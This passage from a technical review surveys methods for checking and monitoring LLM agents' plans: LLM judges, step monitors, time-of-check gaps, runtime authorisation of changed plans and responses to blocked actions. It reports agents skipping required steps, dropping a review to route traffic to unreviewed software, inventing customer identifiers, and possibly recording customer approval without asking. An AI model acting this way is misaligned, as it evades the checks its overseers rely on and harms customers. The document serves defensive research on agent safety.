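Asking an LLM what is wrong with the plan is much easier and requires no specifications, contracts or special language. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tried this on household tasks such as making coffee. They took 100 recordings of people controlling a simulated robot, with 1,408 actions in total, and marked unnecessary actions, contradictory actions and missing steps by hand. An LLM then reviewed each sequence.

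The judge's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its objections that are correct.

| Judge, single review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 68% |
| GPT o4-mini | 93% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85% | 74% |
| Simple programmed rules | 71% | 22% |

Recall usually rose when a second LLM revised the sequence after each review and the judge reviewed it again. No single judge achieved both figures in the paper's summary, "up to 90% recall and 100% precision". The one with 90% recall had 80% precision, and those with 100% precision found at most 68% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision.

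For a safety check, recall matters more, because the agent goes on to take each bad step that the judge misses. A judge that misses one error in ten is useful for tidying up plans but too weak to be the only safeguard on a customer's booking. These figures are only a rough guide to how a judge would perform in that setting, because the sequences came from people rather than an LLM, the errors were mostly clumsy steps rather than broken rules, and the models are old.

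A newer model can do far better on the simpler question of whether a plan is valid. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked models this question about plans from a standard planning test. They also had the same models translate each plan and its goal into formal logic, so that a model checker could check the plan's validity.

| Model | Accuracy as a judge | Accuracy with translation and a model checker | Translations that could not be used |
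|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 6.9% |

The formal method did worse for both models, even though the researchers left the unusable translations out of its score. A model checker gives the right answer about the formula it receives, but the formula may not match the plan. GPT-5's translations sometimes passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Dantas and colleagues cite another benchmark, where GPT-4o wrote planning problems with valid syntax 96.1% of the time but with the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time.

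This is a good argument against having an LLM translate everything again for each plan. It applies less to Soteria, where people have reviewed the specifications and the planner writes the plan directly in the formal language. The agent then works from the same plan that Dafny checked. An attacker can also look for plans that a judge gets wrong. Dantas and colleagues add that a model that can write an unsafe plan may also find reasons to approve it.

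A formal check of the plan is safer for rules that a program can express, and a judge is better kept for questions such as whether the plan makes sense. Long plans are difficult for both. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a large programming task can take hundreds, and the number of situations to search grows quickly with length. An LLM judge doesn't have to search those situations, but the household judges tended to miss errors in which the robot picked something up early and used it much later.

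## Re-checking while the plan runs

Suppose the airline agent's plan for RES123 has passed every check. It looks up the booking, calls No-Flown, calculates the booking's age and cancels only if the results allow it. The agent can still break a rule. The customer may take half an hour to confirm, and the booking may pass 24 hours during that time. The customer may add a request that makes the agent rewrite the rest of its plan. The agent may also skip a step, because many designs don't force it to follow the approved plan.

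### How often agents depart from their plans

Oota and colleagues gave agents a plan without enforcing it and found that the agents often left steps out. They tested the agents on household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the share of runs in which a program found every step in the declared order, as a range across three models.

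| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 5–33% |

Agents follow longer plans in full less often partly because there are more steps at which they can depart from the plan. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would follow all of a five-step plan 33% of the time and all of a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The figures therefore show that a long plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do, but not that agents get more careless when plans are long.

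The measurement is also rough. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with the program had kappa values of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only 0.35, so it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan.

An agent can sensibly depart from its plan in some cases. If it finds the mug on the table, it has no reason to search the cupboards as planned. In the airline case, the harm depends on which step the agent skips. It can safely skip a repeated lookup, but not the No-Flown step.

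One remedy is to make the executor follow the plan. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household tasks when the plan was only in its prompt, 56% when the executor kept to one fixed plan, 63% when it revised the remaining steps after each result, and 84% when an orchestrator split the task into sub-goals and gave them to workers in order. Revising the plan helped all three models on the household tasks, although the fixed plan did better with two of the three on the software repairs. But each revision produces a plan that the validator has not checked.

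### How a step monitor works

Because Soteria normally treats the plan as guidance, its step monitor checks each tool call. The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that gets shorter as results arrive. For example, if Hours-Diff returns 26, the branch leading to cancellation disappears.

The monitor keeps the trace and handles each proposed call as follows:

1. It tests the arguments against the tool's precondition.
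2. It adds the call to the end of the trace provisionally, with the result left blank, and evaluates the safety specifications that restrict this tool.
3. If the longer trace would violate a specification, it blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. Otherwise, the tool runs.
4. It compares the result with the tool's postcondition and stops the task if they don't match. If they do, it records the finished call in the trace and evaluates any specification that depends on the result.
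5. When the task is complete, it evaluates every specification against the whole trace, including duties such as reading a file back after writing it.

He and colleagues give an example in which an agent tries to cancel RES123 too early. Considering only the rule about flown flights, the monitor makes these decisions:

| Proposed call | Trace so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Get-Resv(RES123) | Empty | Allow, since no specification restricts this call |
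| Cancel-Resv(RES123) | Get-Resv | Block, since there is no earlier No-Flown call for RES123 |
| No-Flown(RES123) | Get-Resv | Allow; the tool returns true |
| Cancel-Resv(RES123) | Get-Resv, No-Flown (true) | Allow |

The blocked call never enters the trace, because it never ran.

Monitoring a plan as it runs is much easier than proving properties of it. A proof has to hold for every possible age of the booking, in hours, whereas the monitor checks only the actual age. The trace is a finite list, so the monitor can test "for every call" and "there is a call" by going through the entries, and it needs no theorem prover. An index built at the start lists the specifications that concern each tool.

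The check at the end is weaker than the checks before each call. An agent that forgot to read a file back may still be able to do so, but some duties become impossible if left too late. Checking the whole plan remains useful for these duties, even though the step monitor removed most of the violations in Soteria's tests.

Soteria's strict mode permits only the calls in a fully verified plan. It doesn't compare the trace with the specifications, because the proof already covers every path through the plan. If the agent tries to cancel when the plan has reached No-Flown, the program blocks the call and lists the available calls.

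### Old answers in the trace

A step monitor can check its trace correctly and still allow a call that breaks the airline's rule. The specification allows a cancellation only if an earlier No-Flown call for the same reservation returned true. If the customer boards after that call, the monitor will still allow the cancellation.

It would even do so if the agent then called No-Flown again and got the answer false. The specification asks only whether there is an earlier call that returned true, and there is one. A better version would use the latest answer:

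for every call *c* to Cancel-Resv(*x*), there is an earlier call *d* to No-Flown(*x*) that returned true, and there is no other call to No-Flown(*x*) between *d* and *c*.

This still accepts an old answer if the agent never asks again. To prevent that, the specification could also limit the time between *d* and *c*, but the trace would then have to record clock times. Soteria's specifications compare only the order of the calls.

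The booking's age has the same problem. In He and colleagues' example, the plan receives the current time once, as an input, so calling Hours-Diff again with that input would return the same number however long the customer had taken to reply.

### The gap between check and use

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. The classic case is a program that checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If the name comes to refer to a different file between those two steps, the check no longer applies. An LLM agent can leave a much longer gap between check and use than an ordinary program, because the model has to read one result and decide what to do before it makes the next call.

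Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in AgentDojo's tasks, which involve banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They left out attack tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, and made the remaining 66 into a test suite called TOCTOU-Bench. They went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 of them, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. This count measures how often agents depend on old information, but not how often that information changes.

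They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the request.** An LLM reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Detecting risky pairs of calls.** GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked pairs in which one call could be a check and the other a use. A monitor then watched for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the correct ones and 14% among those that the agent planned.
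- **Fusing tools.** A combined tool made both calls, so the model did not have to think between them. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. Both figures look oddly low next to the 55 vulnerable plans the researchers had found by hand. The automatic detector probably did the counting, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, it probably missed many vulnerable runs, and the fall to 8% is weak evidence that the combination works.

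Fusing is the most promising of the three, but it works only if ordinary code can make the decision that comes between the two calls. For RES123, a single tool could look up the flights and the booking's age, test both conditions and cancel. An agent that has to decide whether an email is urgent before answering it can't use a fused tool in the same way, because the model needs time to read the email.

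The data can change even in a gap of 0.07 seconds. To remove the gap, the system that holds the data has to test the conditions and make the change as one atomic operation, meaning nothing else can alter the data halfway through. An airline can do this in its own booking database, but an agent using someone else's website cannot.

Customers create a longer gap between check and action than the model does. The airline's agent must get an explicit yes before it changes a booking, and the customer may take minutes to answer. The agent's system should therefore check eligibility again after the customer agrees.

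### Pages that change while an agent decides

Websites make the problem worse because they keep changing while the model decides where to click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested 10 open-source agents that can use a browser. There were nine artificial cases and five on real websites, covering three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
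| Layout | An advertisement appears over a link | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes selected the link itself instead of a position on the screen. Selecting the element itself didn't help with the ticket, because the "buy" button was still the right button.

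Jiang and colleagues added a check to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. While the model generates the next action, the browser records changes to the page's contents and to the sizes of its elements. Just before the agent acts, a program checks this record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

Without the check, the agent made a mistake in all 14 cases, even when its prompt warned it to be careful about page changes. With the check, it made no such mistakes in ten runs of each case. The check shortened the time in which the page could change unnoticed from the roughly 10 seconds the agent spent thinking to the about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action.

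These results measure mistakes but not completed tasks. The page changed in every case, so a program that always stopped the agent would have scored just as well. On a page whose advertisements refresh constantly, the real program might stop the agent almost every time, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can cause unnecessary pauses. It would be better to watch only the things the action depends on, such as the ticket's price and the button, but someone must first identify them.

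They also suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition, such as "click Buy only if the price is still $500". The browser would test the condition and click in a single operation, or report that the condition had failed so that the agent could look again. This would close the gap for the page itself, but current browsers can't do it.

### Authorising a changed plan

An agent that changes its plan can drift from its task even when each new tool call looks acceptable. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose requiring approval from a program outside the agent before any change to the plan takes effect.

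In their main example, an agent has to diagnose a failed software deployment. It can select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review of it, and route customers' traffic to the selected version. The agent may use all three actions, but customers must never reach software that nobody has reviewed. Consider two runs:

- **Safe:** select the unreviewed version, record the review, route the traffic.
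- **Unsafe:** select the unreviewed version, route the traffic.

Both runs end with the same action. A list of permitted actions must either allow it in both runs, which exposes customers to unreviewed software, or block it in both, which prevents a legitimate deployment. To get both right, the checker has to verify whether the review took place.

Zhu and Wang start from a task contract, which the person or organisation in charge approves. It sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the states that must never occur, the resources the agent may use, the duties it must perform and the conditions for finishing. Let *L* be the set of permitted sequences and *t* the actions taken so far. The sequences that may still follow are

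*t*⁻¹*L* = {*u* : *t* followed by *u* is in *L*}.

The agent works on a goal, which it can divide into smaller goals with plans of their own. Let *K* be the set of sequences that the larger goal still permits, and *K*′ the set that a proposed new plan could produce. The checker requires

*K*′ ⊆ *K* ∩ *t*⁻¹*L*.

The agent can choose a different method, but the new plan can't include anything the larger goal or the contract rules out. The checker also tests whether the plan could reach a forbidden state, needs too many resources, drops a duty, or could finish without achieving the larger goal. It ignores the agent's written explanation for the change.

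In the deployment example, suppose the agent has selected the unreviewed version. The set *t*⁻¹*L* contains "record the review, route the traffic", but not "route the traffic" on its own. If the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review, its new plan fails the test, and the checker rejects the change before the agent tries to route any traffic. A step monitor with a suitable specification would also prevent the harm, but only when the agent reached the last call.

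### Evidence with a version number

The evidence for each approved plan carries version numbers for the contract, the rules, the relevant facts and the plan itself. Zhu and Wang call this evidence a witness. The checker has four possible answers:

| Answer | Reason |
|---|---|
| Allow | The plan passes every test and the versions are current |
| Deny | The plan breaks a requirement |
| Indeterminate | The checker can't tell, for instance because a fact is missing |
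| Reauthorize | A version has changed since the agent prepared the evidence |

Only "allow" lets the plan go ahead. If the company tightens its deployment rules after the review, the version number of the rules goes up and the old approval no longer counts. The agent then has to stop until the checker has examined the rest of the plan under the new rules, even if those rules turn out to permit it.

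The program checks again just before each action that changes something outside the agent. It first confirms that the action can come next and creates a single-use reservation for that exact action. When the action is ready to take effect, the program compares the versions again. It then records the action, updates the state and uses up the reservation in one atomic operation. A change to the rules after the reservation is made but before the action takes effect cancels the reservation. OpenClaw lacked this protection when it ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy.

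The reservation also helps with repeated requests. If the agent sends the same request twice under the same identifier, the program returns the original receipt without carrying out the action again. An airline could use this to avoid paying a refund twice.

Zhu and Wang prove that this procedure never allows an action outside the contract, provided that every action that matters goes through the program, the program's model of the world is accurate, and version changes and actions happen in a single order. The last assumption is difficult to meet across organisations. If a customer boards a flight and the airport's system doesn't send the update to the airline's, the version number stays the same and the old approval remains valid.

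### The 96 matched cases

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 48 pairs of cases. One case in each pair contained a legitimate change of plan, and the other contained a change or an action that the contract did not allow. They ran several simpler checks on the same cases. All the methods completed the 48 legitimate cases, but they differed widely on the others:

| Method | Prevented | Noticed only afterwards | Not caught |
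|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 0 | 44 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33 | 11 |
| Check of the trace and the planned actions | 37 | 0 | 11 |
| Full authorisation | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Full authorisation stopped 38 of the 48 unacceptable cases before the agent had taken any action that mattered. In five others, it suspended the agent because a version had changed. In the last five, the agent tried to act in the wrong order, and the program let it take the permitted actions, then blocked the next action it tried.

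The most informative comparison is with the check of the trace and the planned actions. This check had access to the permitted sequences, the current state, and all the agent's past and planned actions, but it still missed 11 cases. In five of them, the agent had widened the resources it could use. In another five, the agent relied on outdated evidence. In the remaining case, it combined two sub-plans without showing that they were safe together.

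None of these 11 cases reached a forbidden state, so they were failures of authorisation rather than visible accidents. The trace check could not have caught them because it had no information about resources or versions. A step monitor like Soteria's, which records each call's arguments, could catch some uses of extra resources if someone wrote the right specification. A change in the rules would be harder for it to detect because a list of the agent's past calls contains no sign of the change, and this is the best argument for version numbers.

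The researchers wrote all the cases themselves, and the tests needed no language model. The results show that the program does what its designers intended, but not how often a real agent would propose an unacceptable change, or how many of its useful changes the checker would reject.

The case with two sub-plans points to a problem for teams of agents. Two sub-plans may each be safe and still cause harm when their steps mix, so the checker has to examine every possible order. For sub-plans with lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ, and no restrictions on the order between them, the number of orders is

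(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! × … × ℓₘ!).

Two sub-plans with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, but three sub-plans with four steps each can interleave in 34,650. Zhu and Wang's program checks at most 4,096 orderings. If there are more, it returns "indeterminate", which blocks the combination. Fixing the order of some steps in advance greatly reduces the number of orderings.

### What should trigger a re-check

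A system that repeated every check after every event would be safe but would waste a lot of effort. Different events call for different checks:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes a tool call | The call, against the trace |
| A tool returns a result | The result, against the tool's contract |
| The agent changes its plan | The new plan, from the present state and with the trace so far |
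| A fact that the plan relies on changes | The conditions and approvals that used the fact |
| The rules, permissions or tools change | The whole remaining plan |
| An irreversible action is about to run | Every fact behind it that could have changed |
| The agent finishes | Any duties it has not performed |

The hard part is deciding which facts matter. Zhu and Wang have the operator list them in the task contract, so that other changes don't interrupt the agent. If the list is too short, the agent may act on an approval that no longer holds. If it is too long, the agent will keep stopping unnecessarily, as a browser agent might when an advertisement changes.

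The passing of time needs separate handling, because no message arrives when a booking becomes 24 hours old. As soon as Get-Resv returns the booking time, a program can calculate when that will happen and set the approval to expire then. For example, an approval for a booking made at 16:00 on 14 May expires at 16:00 on 15 May.

The agent shouldn't be responsible for noticing any of these events, because only one of the three models Santos-Grueiro tested regularly checked for changes.

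### Reusing part of a proof

Rechecking the whole plan after each change is the simplest approach, and Zhu and Wang say it may be the right one for small plans. For larger plans, it helps to know which parts of the earlier proof still hold.

Research on re-checking plans predates LLM agents. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, considers agents that represent their plans as finite-state machines and change them as they learn. The developers verify the first plan before the agents start work. After each change, an agent verifies the new plan and repairs it if it breaks a requirement.

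Verification can take too long, especially when several agents work together. In Gordon's example, two rovers and a lander collect samples on another planet. The rovers' plans have two states each and the lander's has three, so the verifier has to check up to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049 combinations, and the number triples with each additional agent.

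Gordon reduces the work of re-checking in two ways. Some kinds of change are proven never to break certain kinds of requirement that the old plan met, so the agent doesn't have to check those requirements again. For other changes, the checker concentrates on the affected part of the plan. One of these methods was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again, though that was the best result and not a typical one.

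It is easy to see why some changes are harmless. Let Runs(*p*) be all the complete traces that a plan *p* can produce. If every trace in Runs(*p*) satisfies the specifications, and a new plan *p*′ can produce only some of the same traces, then *p*′ satisfies them too:

if *p* ⊨ *S* and Runs(*p*′) ⊆ Runs(*p*), then *p*′ ⊨ *S*.

Removing a branch from a plan is often a change of this kind. It can't add a forbidden cancellation, but it can leave the agent stuck. If the planner removed the "Not permitted" branch from the plan for RES123, the agent would have no next step whenever the booking was more than 24 hours old. The checker would have to repeat the progress check, but not the check against the airline's rules.

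Adding a step is riskier because it creates new traces. The checker has to examine the new call and any later steps that depend on what it changes. The proof for the earlier steps still holds if the new step doesn't affect them.

The proof often stays valid when the world changes as well. Soteria's proof for RES123 covers every age of the booking, so it is still correct when the booking turns 25 hours old. The agent only has to get the new age and evaluate the guard again, which will now lead to a refusal. But if the airline shortens the limit from 24 hours to 12, the old proof is about the wrong rule, and the checker needs to examine the plan again.

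Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation, but it can reuse the proofs of its prepared sub-plans. The proof of the larger plan relies only on the sub-plans' contracts, so developers can rewrite the steps inside the refund procedure and verify that procedure alone, as long as its contract stays the same. If the contract of the Cancel-Resv tool changes, every sub-plan that calls the tool needs a new proof.

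## What happens when a plan is rejected

A rejection leaves the customer's request unfinished. If the checker blocks the airline agent from canceling RES123 because the agent hasn't called No-Flown, the agent can call it and try again. If No-Flown has returned false, trying again is pointless, and the agent has to refuse or hand the case to a human.

Designers can choose from five main responses:

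| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the plan and check it again | The agent has done nothing irreversible, and the checker can say what is wrong | The planner repeats its mistake, or "fixes" the plan by refusing the request |
| Substitute a compliant action | One call is at fault and another would move the task forward | The new call obeys the rules but doesn't help the customer |
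| Switch to a prepared fallback | There is no time to replan | The fallback no longer fits the situation |
| Ask a person | The rules leave room for judgement, or a person can supply a missing fact or permission | People are slow, and too many requests wear them out |
| Stop | Leaving things as they are does no harm | The task is half done |

Soteria combines several responses. It repairs plans before they run, offers the agent other steps when its monitor blocks a call, and stops the task if a tool returns a result that contradicts the tool's contract.

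### Repairing a plan before it runs

A plan is easiest to repair before the first tool call, because the planner can discard the whole plan without affecting the customer. When a plan fails a check in Soteria, the planner receives the verifier's error message and advice on fixing that type of error, and can then retry up to eight times.

He and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, with and without the library of sub-plans that Soteria had already verified:

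| Result | With sub-plans | Without sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 33 of 68 | 14 of 60 |
| Passed after repair | 32 | 24 |
| Never passed | 3 | 22 |

Sub-plans helped the planner get more plans right the first time and made the wrong ones easier to fix. With sub-plans, the planner repaired 91% of the plans that failed at first, compared with 52% without them.

The difference comes from the kind of error that remains. Without sub-plans, the planner writes the whole cancellation procedure itself. If it forgets the No-Flown check, it has to add the call, store the result, add a branch for customers who have flown, and reconnect the later steps. Each change can break something else, and He and colleagues found that rule violations tended to persist across retries. With sub-plans, the cancellation procedure already includes the check, and the planner only has to call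 the procedure with the right reservation number. Most of its remaining errors were mistakes in the planning language, such as code that did not compile, which it could correct without redesigning the plan.

A plan that refuses the request can pass validation, so someone has to compare the repaired plan with the request as well as with the rules.

An agent has fewer ways to repair a plan during execution, because it can't undo what it has already done. After a block, Soteria's agent can look for another route in the remaining steps of its plan. If the plan has none, the agent has to work one out itself.

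### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents manage without such a plan, using 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It compared three designs on two fairly small models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest design, the model made its tool calls unchecked. In Triad, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. Triad-Safety added the company's rules to the verifier's instructions.

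An agent had up to three attempts at an action, and the system accepted the third even if the verifier rejected it. The researchers ran every task three times in each design, for 2,970 runs in all. An audit program then checked for changes made before the agent confirmed the customer's identity, irreversible transactions made without the customer's explicit consent, and made-up details such as customer numbers.

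The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without a violation:

| Model and design | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no verifier | 22.7% → 0.0% | 21.2% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad | 25.3% → 0.7% | 20.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety | 23.3% → 0.0% | 21.5% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, no verifier | 28.7% → 0.7% | 4.9% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad | 26.0% → 5.3% | 5.5% → 4.4% |
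| GLM-4-9B, Triad-Safety | 25.3% → 4.7% | 5.5% → 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The agent's recovery rate after a block ranged from 21% in the airline tasks to almost zero in the shop tasks. The checking also takes extra computing, called the "tax".

Safe success was no higher without a verifier in any of the table's comparisons, and GLM-4-9B did slightly better with one. The agents were already failing even when nothing blocked their plans. The table therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, a finding they give their lowest certainty rating because no one has replicated it.

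The recovery figures need the same comparison. Sah and colleagues count a recovery whenever the agent completes the task after an intervention, safely or not, so the natural yardstick is how often agents completed tasks without interruption. They sorted the 1,980 runs that had a verifier:

| What happened in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
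| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection on its own was associated with a drop of less than three percentage points. The verifier may not have caused even that drop, since difficult tasks probably lead to more rejections. The zero for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop is based on only three safety rejections.

The 94% is also less impressive than it sounds. The audit found made-up identifiers in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs (a different figure, though nearly equal to the first), but the system intervened in only about half of the shop runs that had a verifier, so many invented details must have got past it. The verifier was instructed to approve every call that looks up a customer's identity, which helps explain why. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test database accepted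 it. A verifier that followed its instructions would have allowed that call too.

### What the agents did after a block

Sah and colleagues report that the agent failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions, and instead looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. It seldom repeated the rejected action immediately, and more than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the verifier accepted. The agent therefore usually moved on to a permitted action but never completed the task.

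In 28 runs, the agent used up all three attempts at an action. The verifier returned the same reason each time, and only one of these runs ended in success. More retries would therefore have made little difference. Longer conversations didn't help much either. In a separate test on the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% of them with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit further, up to 80 turns, brought no improvement.

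One of the successful recoveries closely resembles the RES123 case. A customer asked for a full refund on a flight, saying they had booked it 10 hours earlier. The record showed a basic economy ticket that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained why. When the customer insisted, the agent relied on the record and passed the case to a human, which was the correct outcome. The verifier's message to the agent had included which condition failed and what to do next.

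Dantas and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis for why blocking might derail an agent. Models may see few refusals in training, so a block puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to err, and each error makes the situation less familiar. In imitation learning theory, an agent with error rate ε per step makes on the order of *T*ε mistakes over *T* steps if errors don't compound, but can make on the order of *T*²ε if they do. For a 20-step task, that is up to 20 times as many, ignoring constants. The small drop after a rejection gives the hypothesis little support by itself.

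### Substituting a compliant call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a system called Agent-C that deals with a bad call while the model is still generating it:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns an order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks a logic solver whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule.
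4. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
5. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C records an error message with the possible reasons, which the model can read before it tries again.

If *t* is the trace so far and *a* is the proposed call, the test in step 3 is whether

there is some continuation *u* such that *t* followed by *a* and *u* satisfies *S*.

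The agent can open a file that it must later close, because it can still close the file before the trace ends. When the agent tries to finish, the solver checks whether any such requirement is still unmet.

The model, not Agent-C, chooses the replacement call from its other likely continuations. With a downloadable model, Agent-C can rewind the text to just before the tool's name and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning.

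Kamath and colleagues also ran their tests on τ-bench. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec's programmed rules and with DynaGuard, in which an LLM judges each call. Both of these reject a bad call and return an error message. The figures are safe success rates:

| Setting and model | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | 26% | 10% | 37% | 53% |
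| Shop, Qwen3-14B | 17% | 8% | 32% | 53% |
| Shop, Qwen3-8B | 11% | 7% | 29% | 42% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 17% | 17% | 39% | 36% |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 15% | 24% | 34% | 35% |
| Airline, Qwen3-8B | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |

Stronger models improved less. The share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without a violation rose from 77% to 80% in the shop and from 42% to 44% in the airline. GPT-5's share rose from 71% to 74% in the shop and from 38% to 43% in the airline. Part of each rise may come from agents avoiding violations on tasks they already completed, rather than from completing more tasks.

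Substitution can also produce calls that satisfy the specification but not its purpose. The researchers gave the agent a tool to record the customer's approval, which some actions require. A model whose action keeps being rejected might call that tool without asking the customer, and a specification that requires only the call would accept it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Model size doesn't explain the contrast. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model in the verifier tax study, and its safe success rate more than tripled with Agent-C.

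The type of checker is a better explanation. Sah and colleagues had a small model judge its own proposals, while Agent-C uses a program. In the table above, which compares checkers on the same benchmark and models, the LLM judge lowered safe success in the shop and had mixed effects in the airline. AgentSpec raised it in every case, although it only blocks calls and explains why. Blocking can therefore work reasonably well, at least when the checker applies the right rules consistently.

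The rules differ too. Agent-C lets an agent open an order only after the agent has looked up the customer who owns it. An invented name fails this check unless it happens to match the owner. Sah and colleagues recommend a similar fix, a program that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result. Their audit may also be stricter than Kamath and colleagues' test, so the two studies' safe success rates aren't directly comparable.

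Recovery guidance probably matters, but there is less evidence for it. When Agent-C rewinds the text, the model continues as if it had never made the bad call, which would avoid the unfamiliar situation that Dantas and colleagues describe. With Qwen3-8B, rewinding gave a safe success rate of 42% in the shop and 39% in the airline, compared with 37% in both when Agent-C prompted the model again from the start. That gain is useful but small compared with the rise from 11% and 12% without a guardrail, so most of the improvement must come from something both versions share, such as the programmed rules or the requirement to make another call.

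Agent-C replaces only one call at a time. Dantas and colleagues found no system that responds to a violation by generating a new plan segment that satisfies all the constraints, and they list this as an open problem. Soteria comes close, since its agent can switch to another branch of a plan that has already passed the checks.

### Fail-safe trajectories in automated driving

A car has no time for eight retries, so it relies on a fallback that a program has already verified.

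*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a car that plans a new trajectory every 0.1 seconds. Each candidate combines what the car intends to do until the next planning cycle with a fail-safe manoeuvre that would take it from there to a safe state, such as a full stop. A program works out everywhere other road users could reach, given limits on their speed and acceleration. If the candidate stays clear of all those places, the car accepts it. If no new candidate passes, the car follows the fail-safe manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle.

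The proof that this keeps the car safe is by induction. Let *H*(*k*) be the statement "at the start of cycle *k*, the car has a verified path to a safe state".

- **Start:** *H*(0) is true because the car sets off from a safe state with a verified path.
- **Step:** Suppose *H*(*k*) is true. If a new trajectory passes, the car follows the first part for one cycle, and the second part is a verified path to a safe state. If none passes, the car follows the old path, and the rest of that path still leads to a safe state. Either way, *H*(*k* + 1) is true.

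So *H*(*k*) is true for every *k*, however bad the planner's suggestions are. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020) use the same idea for a self-driving race car in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their program checks a driving trajectory and an emergency trajectory in each cycle, and if either fails, the car executes the last emergency trajectory that passed. As long as the checker, which is much simpler than the planner, is sound, the planner can be a machine-learning system that changes often and that no regulator could approve. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the requirement to each behaviour the car can choose, so each has its own fail-safe trajectory.

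The proof depends on accurate sensors and realistic limits. Orzechowski and colleagues assume that other drivers exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who goes faster.

In one simulation, a car approaches a T-junction where a container hides the traffic from one side. A car that considers only the vehicles it can see keeps its speed, spots another vehicle too late and can't avoid a collision unless the other driver reacts. With the check, the car allows for a vehicle behind the container and slows down early enough to stop.

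Keeping the car safe this way makes it more cautious. At 9 metres per second with fairly gentle braking, it needs 2.25 seconds to stop, so the program has to predict 2.25 seconds of traffic. Gentler braking would be more comfortable, but the car would take longer to stop. Other vehicles could reach more places in that time, so the car would have to reject more trajectories.

### Why software often can't stop safely

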